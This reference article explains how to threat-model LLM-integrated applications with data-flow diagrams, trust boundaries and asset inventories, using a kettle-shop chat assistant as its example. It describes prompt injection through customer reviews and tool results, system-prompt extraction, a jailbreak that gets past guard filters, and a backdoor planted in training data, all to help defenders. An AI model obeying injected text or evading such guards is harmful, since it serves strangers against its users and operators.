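# Data-flow diagrams and asset inventories for LLM-integrated applications

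## Diagrams, assets and the parts of an LLM application

A data-flow diagram (DFD) shows where a system's data comes from, which programs handle it, where it is stored and where it goes. An asset inventory is a maintained list of the things in a system that are worth protecting. Security teams use both in threat modeling, the practice of working out what could go wrong with a design before an attacker does. Both methods are older than large language models (LLMs), the programs in products such as ChatGPT and Claude that take in text and produce text in reply. Teams now apply both methods to LLM-integrated applications, which send text to an LLM and use what comes back. Examples include customer-service assistants and agents that read email and book meetings.

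### How a data-flow diagram works

A small web shop sells kettles. Customers order through its website, an outside company handles card payments, and the shop keeps its orders in a database. A data-flow diagram can show all of this with four kinds of element.

| Element | Usual symbol | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Rectangle | A person or system outside the team's control | The customer; the payment company |
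| Process | Circle or rounded rectangle | Code that receives data and does something with it | The website |
| Data store | Two parallel lines | Data at rest | The orders database |
| Data flow | Arrow | Data moving between the other elements | An order travelling from customer to website |

These meanings follow *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, in which Shostack describes the method he ran there as an engineer. No formal standard fixes the shapes (O'Reilly, *Chapter 1. Modeling Systems*), so diagrams differ slightly between teams.

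Security teams add a fifth mark, the trust boundary, which is a dotted line drawn wherever data or commands pass between parties, or parts of a system, that the team trusts differently. The shop has one between the customer's browser and the website, because anybody on the internet can send the website anything. It has another between the website and the payment company. The line shows the team where to put checks. According to Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, calls across a boundary often need authentication, and the receiving side may have to validate or block the data. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the drawing, because trust depends on the purpose. For example, people who trust a dentist to treat their teeth would not trust the same dentist with their car's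 spark plugs.

One drawing rarely holds enough detail, so teams draw at several levels. The level 0 diagram of the shop fits on a page and has a single circle for the website. A level 1 diagram opens that circle and shows login, catalogue search, checkout and order tracking as separate processes. This shows that only checkout exchanges data with the payment company and only login reads the password table. Every arrow that enters or leaves the website at level 0 must reappear at level 1, attached to one of the smaller processes. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram depth layers* requires level 0 for every system and level 1 for most, and keeps two deeper levels for highly sensitive systems and for critical ones such as operating-system kernels. According to Shostack, a typical DFD at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements, depending mainly on how many trust boundaries there were and how much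 detail the crossings needed.

A DFD doesn't show decisions, loops or the order of events. Kozar (1997), in *Representing Systems With Data Flow Diagrams*, compares it to a road map, which shows every road but no itinerary. The shop's diagram has an arrow from checkout to the payment company because payment data will need to go that way at some point. It doesn't show that checkout looks at the stock first or retries a declined card twice. Programmers find this hard to get used to. According to Microsoft's *threat modeling once again*, the most common beginner's mistake is drawing the flow of code instead of the flow of data. This matters because threats arrive with the data. Microsoft suggests a separate sequence diagram where the order of steps matters.

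Data-flow diagrams leave out control flow, which is mostly a strength for security work. An attacker doesn't have to follow the usual sequence of steps, so it is safer to study every path the data could take. The drawback is that two systems with identical data flows can behave very differently, depending on the rules their processes follow.

Hernan and colleagues also give rules for spotting a bad diagram, and illustrate them with an imaginary company that collects sales files from its staff and analyses them on a server. In the first draft of the diagram, the analysis program wrote its results to a database that nobody read. Somebody will read those results, and that person's access is part of the security problem, even though the customer never mentioned any readers and a designer might have called them out of scope. Every store in the diagram therefore needs both a writer and a reader.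 Data also has to pass through a process to enter or leave a store, since a person can't put data on a disk directly.

### From structured analysis to security

The notation comes from structured analysis, a 1970s method for specifying software. Tom DeMarco's book *Structured Analysis and System Specification*, usually dated 1979, did much to spread it. DeMarco (2002), in *Structured Analysis*, traced the idea to Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1960s, where Erna Hoover's simulation team had drawn a telephone switch as a network of parts joined by flows of information, with the more complicated parts drawn as networks of their own. The engineers building the switch found the written specifications almost impossible to work from and used the drawing instead. DeMarco used the technique in later projects and began teaching it as a two-day course in 1975.

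DeMarco came to think that the book had been too persuasive. Data flow described control systems such as telephone switches very well, but it was less useful for describing business systems built around a database, where the structure of the stored data mattered more. By 2001 DeMarco considered data flow "one of the essential views, not the only one".

Security teams adopted the notation about two decades after the book. Microsoft first wrote down a threat-modeling method in 1999, in an internal paper by Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder, and DFDs became its standard diagram over the following years. Shostack says DFDs were chosen because they are easy to understand and because they focus on data, which many software attacks travel through. The trust boundary came in with this security use. In *Data Flow Diagrams 3.0*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack later called it the "critical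 addition" that separates version 2 of the notation from the 1970s original. When a reviewer of the earlier paper asked for evidence that Microsoft's approach was right, Shostack replied that the claim was only that it was useful.

Drawing a diagram is still standard advice. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from a security group at the web's main standards body, recommends drawing a system's components and the flows between them, and suggests a simplified DFD as one way to do this. It also recommends giving each element a short identifier and describing them all in a dictionary, so that people discussing a threat can be sure they mean the same element.

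Once the diagram is finished, the team goes through it systematically, usually with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). In the version that Hernan and colleagues describe, the type of element determines which threats the team looks for. The team checks a process for all six, a data flow or data store for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and an external entity for only spoofing and repudiation. If the team draws a component as an external entity rather than a process, it will therefore check that component for two kinds of threat instead of six.

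### Assets and the inventory

An asset is something whose secrecy, integrity or availability is worth protecting, either for itself or because it protects something else. Customers' home addresses are the first kind, because a stranger reading them causes harm directly. If the shop encrypts those addresses, the key becomes an asset of the second kind, because a thief who copies the encrypted records needs it to read them. A list that left out the key because it isn't customer data would miss something the secrecy of the addresses depends on.

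Practitioners have several names for this split. The documentation of threatware, a threat-modeling tool, separates "functional" assets, which are an attacker's end goal, from "technical" assets, which an attacker compromises on the way there. In a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack uses three groups: things you want to protect, things attackers care about, and stepping stones. An item can belong to more than one group.

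*CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, published by OWASP, a nonprofit that issues software-security guidance, uses a college library website as its example. The assets it lists include personal data and login details, but also the website's availability, access to the audit records, and abilities such as creating users or running queries on the database. The ability to run queries counts as an asset because someone who can query the database can read its data without stealing it.

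OWASP's table has four columns: an identifier, a name, a description that explains why the asset needs protection, and the kinds of user with access. That is enough to discuss a design, but a team that has to act on the list when something goes wrong also needs to know who is responsible for the asset, where it is, and how bad the damage would be. It also helps to list who can read the asset separately from who can change it. For the shop, a few rows might look like this.

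| Asset | Owner | Location | Who can read it | Who can change it | Harm if compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer addresses, encrypted | Customer-service manager | Orders database | Website, support staff | Website | Strangers learn where customers live; parcels go astray |
| Key to the addresses | Lead engineer | Key-storage service | Website | Lead engineer | A copied database becomes readable; if the key is lost, the shop can't read its own records |
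| Access token for the payment company | Lead engineer | Website configuration | Website | Lead engineer | Someone issues refunds in the shop's name |
| Product prices | Sales manager | Catalogue database | Everyone | Sales staff | Kettles sell for a penny |

The table includes prices because they need protection even though they aren't secret. If it had only a single "access" column, prices would seem to need no protection.

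According to Microsoft's guidance, threats are easier to identify once a team has identified its assets. Shostack took nearly the opposite view on the Shostack + Friends Blog (2014), arguing that there is "no direct line from assets to threats", that discussing assets often fails to improve a threat model, and that it helps people less the closer they are to the code. His objection has some merit. The inventory's row for the encryption key shows why its loss would be a disaster but not how a thief would reach it. The diagram shows the paths a thief could take, but an arrow carrying product prices looks the same as one carrying the key. The two documents are more useful together, provided that the locations in the inventory are elements that appear on the diagram.

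### What an LLM adds to the shop

Now the shop adds an assistant that answers customers' questions. The shop rents the model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and reaches it over the internet. The shop supplies the application code, which is the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, parses its output and runs any function calls the output contains. Suppose a customer types, "Has my kettle shipped, and can I descale it with vinegar?"

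1. The application code converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then searches a vector store, a database of embeddings kept alongside the text they came from, and finds a passage on descaling in the kettle's manual. Looking up relevant text and adding it to the model's input in this way is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
2. The code joins several pieces of text into a single sequence. They are the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions ("be polite, discuss only our products"), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, the passage from the manual, and the new question. All the text that the model receives in one call is its context window. (OpenAI and other providers also use the term for the maximum size of that text, usually counting the model's output as well.)
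3. The model returns text. Here it is a tool call, which is output that the application code reads as a request to run a function, in this case one that looks up an order. The model runs nothing itself.
4. The code looks up the order, adds the result to the sequence and calls the model again. This time the output is an answer, and the code passes it to the customer.
5. The code may also save a note, say that this customer owns the steel kettle. Text saved from one session and placed in the context window of later ones is the application's memory.

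The second call, in step 4, has to include everything that was in the first, because model calls are normally stateless, so the model retains nothing from one call to the next. A chat that seems continuous to the customer is a series of separate calls, each carrying a longer transcript than the last. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation every time. It adds that developers may write the model's earlier replies themselves, which is convenient for testing. However, this also lets anyone who can edit the shop's stored transcripts change what the model appears to have said earlier, and the model has no record of its own to compare with the transcript.

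Some services will now store the conversation for the developer. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", but it also offers conversation objects that persist across sessions and devices. It keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, but this limit does not apply to responses attached to a conversation. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, in which a thread expires five minutes after its last request and is deleted within an hour of its last use. These features spare the developer from resending the text, but the earlier conversation still goes into the model's input, and OpenAI charges for it again on every turn. If the shop uses one of these features, its diagram gains a data store of customers' messages on the far side of a trust boundary, and its inventory needs a row for that store.

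Joining everything into one sequence also means that the model reads text from more and less trusted sources in the same way. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) lists what commonly makes up a model's input: the user's text, conversation history, system prompts, retrieved text, tool descriptions and tool results. These can come from five different parties with five different degrees of trust. Providers do label parts of the input. In the scheme described in OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, for example, the developer's instructions take precedence over the user's. But a label works only to the extent that training has made the model follow it, so it is much weaker than a database permission, which the software enforces every time.

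The weakness, in which a model follows text from an untrusted party as an instruction, is called prompt injection. For example, a customer of the shop might review a kettle and add a line asking any assistant that summarises the reviews to do so in rhyme. Another customer who later asks the assistant what people think of the kettle would then get a poem. This is harmless, but a stranger with no authority over the assistant has changed what it tells someone else, without breaking into anything or seeing the system prompt or the other customer's question. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this capability "contribute", the power to add to an asset without being able to read it, and consider it uniquely common and damaging in AI systems.

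On a DFD, the rhyme follows six ordinary arrows, from the reviewer to the website, into the review database, out to the application code, over to the model, back to the code and on to the customer. The shop needs all six. The inventory lists the reviews and records that any customer can change them. Both documents are accurate, and a careful reader might guess the problem from them, but neither has a place to record whether the model will treat a sentence in a review as text to summarise or as an instruction to follow. What do these two tools capture about an application built around a model, and what do they miss?

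## The 2023 AI Village diagram of a chat application

In June 2023, a security consultant who uses the name GTKlondike published *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, an early threat model of a chat application. It appeared on the website of AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists who work on AI security. The post contains a level 0 data-flow diagram with three trust boundaries, and it lists seven vulnerabilities. To limit the scope, GTKlondike used a hypothetical application and set aside ordinary website flaws to concentrate on those that a model introduces.

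### Four elements in a row

The diagram shows data passing along a chain of four elements. Users and other outside sources of text, such as web pages and emails, are at one end. The LLM is next, followed by server-side functions that look things up or take actions. Private data sources, such as internal documents and databases, are at the other end. In the kettle shop, a customer's question would go to the model, the model would send a request to the function that looks up orders, and the function would query the orders database.

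Trust boundary TB01 lies between the outside sources and the LLM, TB02 between the LLM and the functions, and TB03 between the functions and the private data.

At its outermost boundary, an ordinary website mostly checks what the customer sends. The customer's browser trusts what comes back, because the shop's programmers wrote it. GTKlondike treated this boundary, TB01, as one that needs checks in both directions, because an LLM's output depends on whatever text went into it. An honest customer who asks about a kettle can get a reply shaped by a stranger's review. The rhyme was harmless, but a reply could also contain a link to a fake payment page, or code that the customer's browser would run. The shop therefore also has to check the model's answers before displaying them.

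Microsoft now gives similar advice to developers who use its Agent Framework. It classes users' messages, the model's replies and tool results as untrusted. Only the system message counts as trusted, and only if the developer keeps outside text out of it.

The main issue at TB03 is authorization, the decision about who may see or do what. GTKlondike argued that the application has to make this decision outside the model, because an LLM has no concept of authorization. If the model's input includes a stranger's address, the model can output it. A system prompt line such as "only discuss the customer's own orders" cannot replace a database permission.

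Suppose the order function takes an order number from the model's output and reads the database through an account with access to every order. A customer who types in a neighbour's order number then gets the neighbour's delivery details, without any prompt injection. The customer logged in before the chat began, so a safer function adds the customer's account to the query and returns the order only if it belongs to that account, whatever number the model outputs.

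OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* recommends something similar, though its stated aim is to reduce the model's work. If the application already has an order number, say from a menu the customer used earlier, OpenAI suggests leaving it out of the function's parameters and letting the code supply it. This also stops an attacker from choosing the number.

GTKlondike applied the STRIDE checklist to the boundaries and found seven vulnerabilities. The kettle shop examples are additions to the original list.

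| | Vulnerability | In the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside text can override the system prompt | A review makes the assistant answer in rhyme |
| 2 | Users can change the model's settings, such as the length of its answers | The website accepts a length setting from the browser, and a stranger runs up the shop's bill |
| 3 | Users type in sensitive information | A customer pastes in a card number, which goes to the company that runs the model |
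| 4 | The model can't reliably keep anything in its input secret | The system prompt mentions wholesale prices, and a customer gets them out |
| 5 | Outsiders can influence the output, so it is unsafe to use unfiltered | Text from a review ends up inside a database query |
| 6 | Results from server-side functions go straight back into the model | A delivery note on an order becomes part of the model's next input |
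| 7 | The model has no concept of who may see which data | A customer asks about a neighbour's order and gets an answer |

A customer who pastes in a card number isn't attacking anybody, so a team that looks only for attackers would miss that risk. The model can reveal whatever is in its input, and it doesn't enforce permissions. These two weaknesses overlap but need different remedies. The shop can leave wholesale prices out of the system prompt, but the model needs order details to answer customers' questions, so the function that fetches those details should check that the customer is allowed to see them.

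The list of seven vulnerabilities has held up better than the diagram, which has no separate element for the application code. The model therefore appears to exchange data directly with users and functions, although ordinary software handles all its input and output. The diagram also omits the system prompt, saved conversations and logs. A level 0 diagram is supposed to leave things out, but a team that applies STRIDE element by element checks only what it has drawn, and several of the seven vulnerabilities arise in the missing parts.

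### One support-chat turn at level 1

The level 1 version below is this reference's illustration, not GTKlondike's. It follows the customer's earlier question about shipping and vinegar, which takes one document lookup and one order-status call to answer. The shop rents its model from another company, computes embeddings in its own code, and keeps the system prompt and tool definitions in a configuration store.

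| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Application code | The question, with proof that the customer has logged in |
| 2 | Conversation store | Application code | Earlier turns of the chat |
| 3 | Configuration store | Application code | System prompt and tool definitions |
| 4 | Application code | Vector store | Embedding of the question |
| 5 | Vector store | Application code | Passage on descaling from the manual |
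| 6 | Application code | Model | First call: system prompt, tool definitions, earlier turns, passage, question |
| 7 | Model | Application code | Text naming the order-status function |
| 8 | Application code | Order function | Request for the order's status, with the customer's account added by the code |
| 9 | Order function | Orders database | Query, using the shop's own credentials |
| 10 | Orders database | Order function | Order record |
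| 11 | Order function | Application code | "Shipped on Tuesday" |
| 12 | Application code | Model | Second call: everything in flow 6, plus the tool call and its result |
| 13 | Model | Application code | Text of the answer |
| 14 | Application code | Customer | Displayed answer |
| 15 | Application code | Conversation store | The new turn, including the tool call and result |
| 16 | Application code | Log | Record of what happened |

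Flows 1 and 14 cross the boundary between the customer and the shop. Flows 6, 7, 12 and 13 cross the boundary between the shop and the company that runs the model. TB01 at level 0 has become two boundaries with the application code between them, where the shop can inspect traffic in each direction.

No flow runs directly from the model to the order function, although the level 0 diagram shows one crossing TB02 and developers often say that the model "calls" a tool. In flow 7, the model produces text consisting of a function's name and some arguments in a structured format. OpenAI's guide describes a five-step process in which the application executes the code in the third step. The guide's sample program picks out tool calls from the model's output, compares the function's name with the one it recognises, extracts the arguments and runs the function. If the developer deleted those lines,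 the model would still produce the same text, but the function wouldn't run.

The credentials for the orders database belong to the shop's code, and the model never receives them. But an attacker who influences the model's output may still get that code to use them on the attacker's behalf. Security teams should prevent this between flows 7 and 8, where ordinary code has received the request but hasn't acted on it yet. Microsoft advises developers to treat the arguments like input from a stranger on the internet. The code should check them against a list of allowed values where possible, limit their type and length, and never insert them directly into a database query.

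Microsoft also recommends having a person approve calls that change data, send messages, spend money or can't be undone. By default, its Agent Framework runs every tool without approval. If the shop wanted staff to approve refunds, its diagram would need two more flows between those same two steps, one to send the proposed refund to a member of staff and one to return the decision.

The tool's result also needs attention because it goes into the next call, in flow 12. The orders database appeared safely at the far end of the chain at level 0, but it is also a source of text for the model. An order record might include a delivery note that a customer wrote. If the function returned the entire record, the note would go into the model's input along with the shipping date. In the table, the function returns only the date, which is enough to answer the question.

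The numbers are only an aid to the reader, since a DFD doesn't record order or repetition. According to OpenAI, a response can contain no tool calls, one or several, and the application can repeat the loop as often as the task requires. In one turn, flows 7 to 12 might therefore happen five times, or flows 7 to 11 might not happen at all. A team that wants to cap the number of refunds in a conversation has to write that rule outside the diagram.

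Calls to some tools never pass through the shop's code. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. The shop usually sees a server tool's results without having handled the call, so it can't check the request first. If the shop uses web search this way, its diagram needs a process for the search tool and a flow from that process to the web, both on Anthropic's side of the boundary. The arrow still doesn't start at the model, because Anthropic's software runs the search.

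### Which element represents what

Choosing the right element for each piece of text is harder. The notation has rules for this, but an LLM application tends to use the same text in several ways. The table lists the choices behind the level 1 version and where another team might reasonably differ.

| Item | DFD element | Where the choice is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Data store, then part of flows 6 and 12 | A team may treat it as part of the model, which hides the question of who can edit it |
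| User turn | Data flow from an external entity | Little dispute, though it also becomes stored data once the application saves it |
| Retrieved document | Data flow from the vector store | The shop stores it, but an outsider may have written it |
| Vector store | Data store | It belongs outside the shop's boundary if another company hosts it |
| Tool definition | Data store, then part of flows 6 and 12 | A team may draw only the function it describes, but the model reads the description as text |
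| Tool result | Data flow from the function, then part of flow 12 | The shop's own function returns it, yet it may contain outsiders' text |
| Memory | Data store; this turn doesn't use it | A team may merge it with the conversation store, although it outlasts the conversation |
| Output | Data flow from the model | The same arrow carries answers to display and requests to act on |
| Log | Data store | Teams may omit it, because the chat works without it |

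The retrieved document shows why location is a poor guide to trust. GTKlondike's diagram has web pages and emails at the outer end of the chain and internal documents at the inner end. If the shop copies its customers' reviews into the vector store, strangers' text moves from one end to the other without becoming any more reliable. A label on the flow that gives the original writer would preserve that information. (The vector store also holds several assets with different needs, which Intel's inventory of a document-retrieval system separates.)

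Tool definitions end up next to the system prompt. OpenAI inserts them into the system message. Anthropic's *Define tools* prints the template that its service uses, which puts the tool definitions before the developer's system prompt. Anyone who can edit a tool's description can therefore write in the part of the input that is supposed to have the most authority. If the shop installs another company's tool, that company's wording goes there too. The template also shows that the provider does some of the assembly after flow 6, on its own machines, where the shop's code can't inspect the result.

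The conversation store carries a related risk, because each saved message has a label showing whether it came from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Microsoft warns that someone who compromises the storage could change those labels and give a message more authority than it had. With the log, the main concern is secrecy. At its most detailed setting, Agent Framework's log includes the full text of every message, and Microsoft tells developers never to use that setting in a live system. In the shop's inventory, such a log would need the same protection as customers' addresses, because customers type their addresses into the chat.

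The model is the hardest element to place. The level 1 version treats it as a process with its own trust boundary, because a team that drew it as an external entity and applied STRIDE by element would skip tampering, information disclosure and elevation of privilege, which cover most of GTKlondike's list. An external entity would otherwise suit a rented model, which is outside the team's control, and Microsoft describes the model service as an external endpoint that its framework doesn't control. NCC Group, a security consultancy, goes further than the level 1 version and treats the model as a potential attacker.

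### Prompt assembly as a boundary

Later diagrams tend to have more boundaries and put the application code at the centre. Microsoft's guidance for Agent Framework lists four boundaries: the model service, the store of past conversations, the services that supply context such as memories and retrieved documents, and whatever the tools connect to. Each separates the application from something it exchanges data with, so the layout is a hub with spokes rather than a chain like GTKlondike's. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a healthcare system, uses eight boundaries, including separate ones for the application code, interaction with the LLM, model management and logging.

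More boundaries help only if they are in the right places. The healthcare study treats flows that cross a boundary as possible attack paths and assumes that flows within one are secure, because the parts trust each other. This is a normal way to keep the work manageable, but it could go badly wrong in the kettle shop, where the reviews and the system prompt both sit in the shop's own storage. A single boundary around that storage would exempt the path the rhyme took from scrutiny.

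Microsoft's February 2026 post *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* addresses this gap. It describes the prompt assembly pipeline, which gathers text and joins it into the model's input, as "a first-class security boundary" because assumptions about trust build up as an application retrieves, transforms, saves and reuses text. Microsoft also argues that AI systems are more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries.

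This is an unusual use of the word, because a trust boundary normally runs between two elements and prompt assembly happens inside one. In the level 1 diagram, the customer's question, the earlier turns, the system prompt and the manual passage enter the application code in flows 1, 2, 3 and 5, and leave together in flow 6. To draw Microsoft's boundary, the shop would have to split the application code into smaller processes, one of which only assembles prompts. That requires a level 2 diagram, which Microsoft's guidance on diagram depth reserves for highly sensitive systems.

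The extra work seems justified for applications that read text from outsiders. Before assembly, the code can identify the source of each piece of text and use that information, for instance to leave out reviews when the model has access to refunds. Afterwards, only the labels distinguish the pieces, so assembly is the last point before the model at which ordinary software can enforce a rule about sources. Microsoft's post offers this idea as advice and includes no measurements of how many failures begin at assembly.

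Microsoft's companion guidance, *Complete AI threat modeling*, says teams should map how the application constructs prompts, when it reads memory, which tools it can invoke, what outside data it takes in and where a person must approve something. It also tells teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design. TROOPERS's *Every Component Passed Review*, slides from a 2026 security conference, divides an agent into zones such as input, tool execution, memory and messages between agents, and requires a boundary at every hand-off. The slides regard a DFD with no such boundaries as only a component diagram.

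### What AWS and Microsoft ask teams to draw

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, covers the diagram and the surrounding paperwork together in AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, which grew out of a talk at its 2023 conference. It asks a team to document four things:

- data-flow diagrams that follow the important flows from request to response and explain what happens at each step;
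- assumptions about how people will use the system and how the model will interact with other parts, such as how a RAG application will authenticate itself to the store it reads;
- the main design decisions, with the reasons for them;
- the business context, including how critical the system is, what data it handles, and whether secrecy, integrity or availability matters most.

The level 1 table meets the first requirement for one kind of turn. It doesn't record that the shop assumes customers will ask only about kettles, or why the shop chose to rent a model. Without such records, a manager who later lets the assistant issue refunds may not know that the original designers assumed it could only read.

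AWS then has teams write each threat as a sentence with a fixed structure: who could act, what they would need, what they could do, what would follow and which assets would be harmed. For the shop, a team might write, "A customer with an account can ask for someone else's order number, which leads the assistant to reveal a stranger's address, harming the secrecy of the orders database." The format ties the diagram to the inventory because the action has to follow a path on the diagram and the sentence has to end with an asset. AWS's examples involve a medical application in which injected prompts return or delete other patients' records. One remedy it lists is a permission check on high-risk actions that keeps authentication details separate from the prompt, which applies GTKlondike's argument about authorization.

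Microsoft's *Reference data flows and threat models for security evaluations*, part of a series on designing agents, describes a more abstract data flow. A user's prompt enters as raw data and goes to an orchestrator, which identifies what the user wants and matches the request to a response. The orchestrator may repeat this process several times. To summarise someone's emails, for example, it must first make tool calls that connect the user's identity to the right email account. Microsoft treats every step as a possible security boundary and a place for controls.

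The orchestrator in this diagram can be either a language model or ordinary code, and a single circle marked "orchestrator" doesn't show which. Microsoft's *Agent architecture components*, from the same series, lists the orchestrator and the language model as separate components, but it too allows a model to do the orchestrating. It recommends a model for work that tolerates variation, such as summaries, and code for processes that need the same result every time. The distinction matters even more for security. The check between flows 7 and 8 is a rule if the shop's orchestrator is code, but if the orchestrator is another model with no such code behind it, the check is just more text that an attacker may be able to influence.

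### PHANTOM-B

Shostack has argued that the notation can stay as it is. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper dated July and presented at the Black Hat security conference in August, maintains that DFDs don't need extending to cover LLMs. Nor, in Shostack's view, do they need it for MCP servers, programs that offer tools to models through a common standard. The paper adds a new list of questions instead. Its name is an acronym for eight threats to consider wherever an application calls an LLM:

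- **P**rompt injection
- **H**allucination, or output that conflicts with facts or common sense
- **A**nthropomorphization, or treating the model as if it were a person
- **N**on-explainability
- **T**raining issues, such as bad or poisoned data
- **O**ver-reliance on the model
- **M**issing security engineering
- **B**iases

The PHANTOM-B list is for teams that use models, not teams that train them, and it deliberately omits defences. Shostack tried to remove anything that standard practice should already find, except for the catch-all about missing security engineering. *Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026) therefore describes PHANTOM-B as a complement to STRIDE. The white paper shows how to use the two together on a DFD of a product that runs a model downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. STRIDE applies to the whole diagram, and the eight new threats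 apply to a marked area containing the front end and the model.

The level 1 version of the shop's assistant supports Shostack's position on notation, since it needs no new shapes. The healthcare study also used ordinary DFD elements, and added a category of "conversational" threats, which manipulate a model through its input or context. But STRIDE assigns its questions by shape. The order function and the model are both processes, so they get the same six questions, even though only the model can process a review as an instruction. The marked area in Shostack's diagram distinguishes the two, and without some such mark a reader can't tell where to ask the extra questions.

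Some of the eight threats have little to do with paths. Suppose the manual warns against using vinegar on this kettle, the vector store returns the right passage, and the model's answer recommends vinegar anyway. All 16 flows have worked as designed and no attacker is involved, but the customer ruins the kettle. A team would be more likely to catch this through its inventory, if the inventory included the correctness of the assistant's advice. Microsoft's February post similarly lists user safety and users' trust in the output among the assets to protect, and warns that teams often neglect such abstract assets.

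The evidence for PHANTOM-B comes mainly from experience. Shostack developed it with clients that included large cloud companies and banks, and writes in *Why PHANTOM-B?* that applying it to any LLM deployment takes under an hour. The white paper's example of over-reliance comes from a training course, where a student called an LLM-made diagram "pretty good". The diagram had no trust boundaries, although the class had already discussed why they matter.

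## Intel's asset inventory of a document-retrieval system

In May 2025, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel published a method for deriving threats directly from a list of assets, which Shostack has argued can't be done. A team using the method records next to each asset what an attacker could do to it, and describes known attacks in the same vocabulary. A person or a program can then compare the two lists to find the attacks that could work.

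### Matching capabilities to attacks

Security teams usually describe damage to an asset as a loss of secrecy, integrity or availability. The Intel method divides these into finer degrees. The table lists the main ones, with added examples from the kettle shop.

| Capability | Meaning | In the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | A thief copies the orders database |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | A customer sees a neighbour's order |
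| Indirectly inspect | Learn about it from its effects | A rival works out the system prompt from the assistant's answers |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it | Someone with a stolen password rewrites the system prompt |
| Make limited changes | Change some of it, or change it within limits | A customer edits the delivery note on an order |
| Influence | Affect it through a related asset | A review changes the assistant's answer |
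| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it | The same review becomes part of the model's input |
| Withhold | Stop others from using it | A flood of requests takes the assistant offline |

Some capabilities include others. Someone who can rewrite the system prompt can also add a line to it, so the team only has to record the stronger capability. The analysis then has five steps.

1. The team lists its assets at each stage of the system's life: collecting data, training the model and running it. An asset may be more exposed at one stage than at another. A training program has to read its dataset but never needs to write to it. If the team enforces read-only access, an attacker who takes over that program can't permanently change the data.
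2. For each asset, the team records the capabilities an attacker could gain through weaknesses in the team's own systems. Ordinary security reviews supply many of these. A hardware engineer who knows nothing about attacks on AI can still report that a fault in a chip would let someone briefly alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
3. For components that other organisations made, the team writes down what it assumes an attacker could have done to them, and why. It might trust a model from a large company more than one from an anonymous account. Wide use, independent research or a machine-readable record of the model's origins can also justify an assumption.
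4. Somebody breaks each known attack down into the least that an attacker must be able to do to each asset. This work doesn't depend on the product, so many teams can share it.
5. The team compares its records with the attacks. An attack is in scope only if the records satisfy every one of its requirements. Otherwise the team notes which requirement is missing.

The Intel researchers have written a program that carries out step 5. Choosing defences comes afterwards.

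The worked example is a backdoor in an image classifier that blocks offensive advertisements. The attacker picks a faint visual pattern and arranges for the classifier to learn that any image containing it is harmless. The attacker has to be able to contribute to the training data, so that the classifier learns the pattern, and to make limited changes to the inputs, so that the offensive advertisement contains it. An attacker who has planted the pattern but can't afford advertising space gains nothing. If the attacker buys the space without having altered the training data, the classifier will probably still block the advertisement.

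The researchers describe four ways to corrupt the training data. Three alter legitimate examples in a public dataset, in the company's storage, or in memory just before training. The fourth is to submit innocent-looking advertisements and wait for the company to collect them for retraining. The word "contribute" in the requirement covers this fourth route. If the team had written "change the training data" instead, it could have secured its storage and declared the backdoor out of scope while its retraining process still accepted images from strangers.

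The same reasoning applies to the rhyming review in the kettle shop. The reviewer has complete control over one review but can only contribute to the model's input as a whole, which is enough for prompt injection.

### Enterprise RAG

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply the method to Enterprise RAG, Intel's software for companies that want an LLM to answer questions from their internal documents. They list seven assets: the company's source documents, the embedding model, the vector database, the LLM, a dataset for adapting the LLM to the company, users' queries, and the generated responses. They also divide the system into four zones.

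| Zone | Assets | What an attacker might do | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise data | Source documents, email, technical databases | Steal or poison the data | Access controls, validation, integrity checks |
| Data processing | Embedding model, vector database, shared file storage | Steal the model, poison embeddings, add fake data | Checks on embeddings, anomaly detection |
| LLM processing | Reranker, LLM, guards | Extract prompts, get past the guards | Filters on input and output |
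| Monitoring | Metrics, system fingerprint | Tamper with logs, learn about the defences | Logs that nobody can alter, live monitoring |

The reranker is a model that sorts search results by relevance, and the guards are filters that check text before and after it reaches the LLM.

The zones don't quite match the list of seven assets. The queries, the responses and the dataset for adapting the LLM belong to no zone, while the reranker, the guards and the monitoring data are in zones but not on the list. The system prompt is in neither. A company using the case as a template would need to merge the zones' contents with the list and add what both omit.

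One attack in the case is a jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to produce output its rules forbid. The attacker must be able to write the query, get past the guard and receive the unfiltered answer. The researchers judged that the documents and the vector database were well protected and that the guard was the weak point, so they recommended work on the guard. This is a sensible use of the method, because blocking any one of the three requirements stops the attack.

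### Two paths that meet in the vector store

The case describes how documents enter the system and how questions pass through it. A data-flow diagram should show these as separate paths, because they run at different times and start with different people. In simplified form:

| Path | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion 1 | Files, email, chat, databases | Extraction code | Original documents |
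| Ingestion 2 | Extraction code | Embedding model | Short passages |
| Ingestion 3 | Embedding model | Vector store | Embeddings, stored with their passages |
| Query 1 | User | Gateway | A question, after login |
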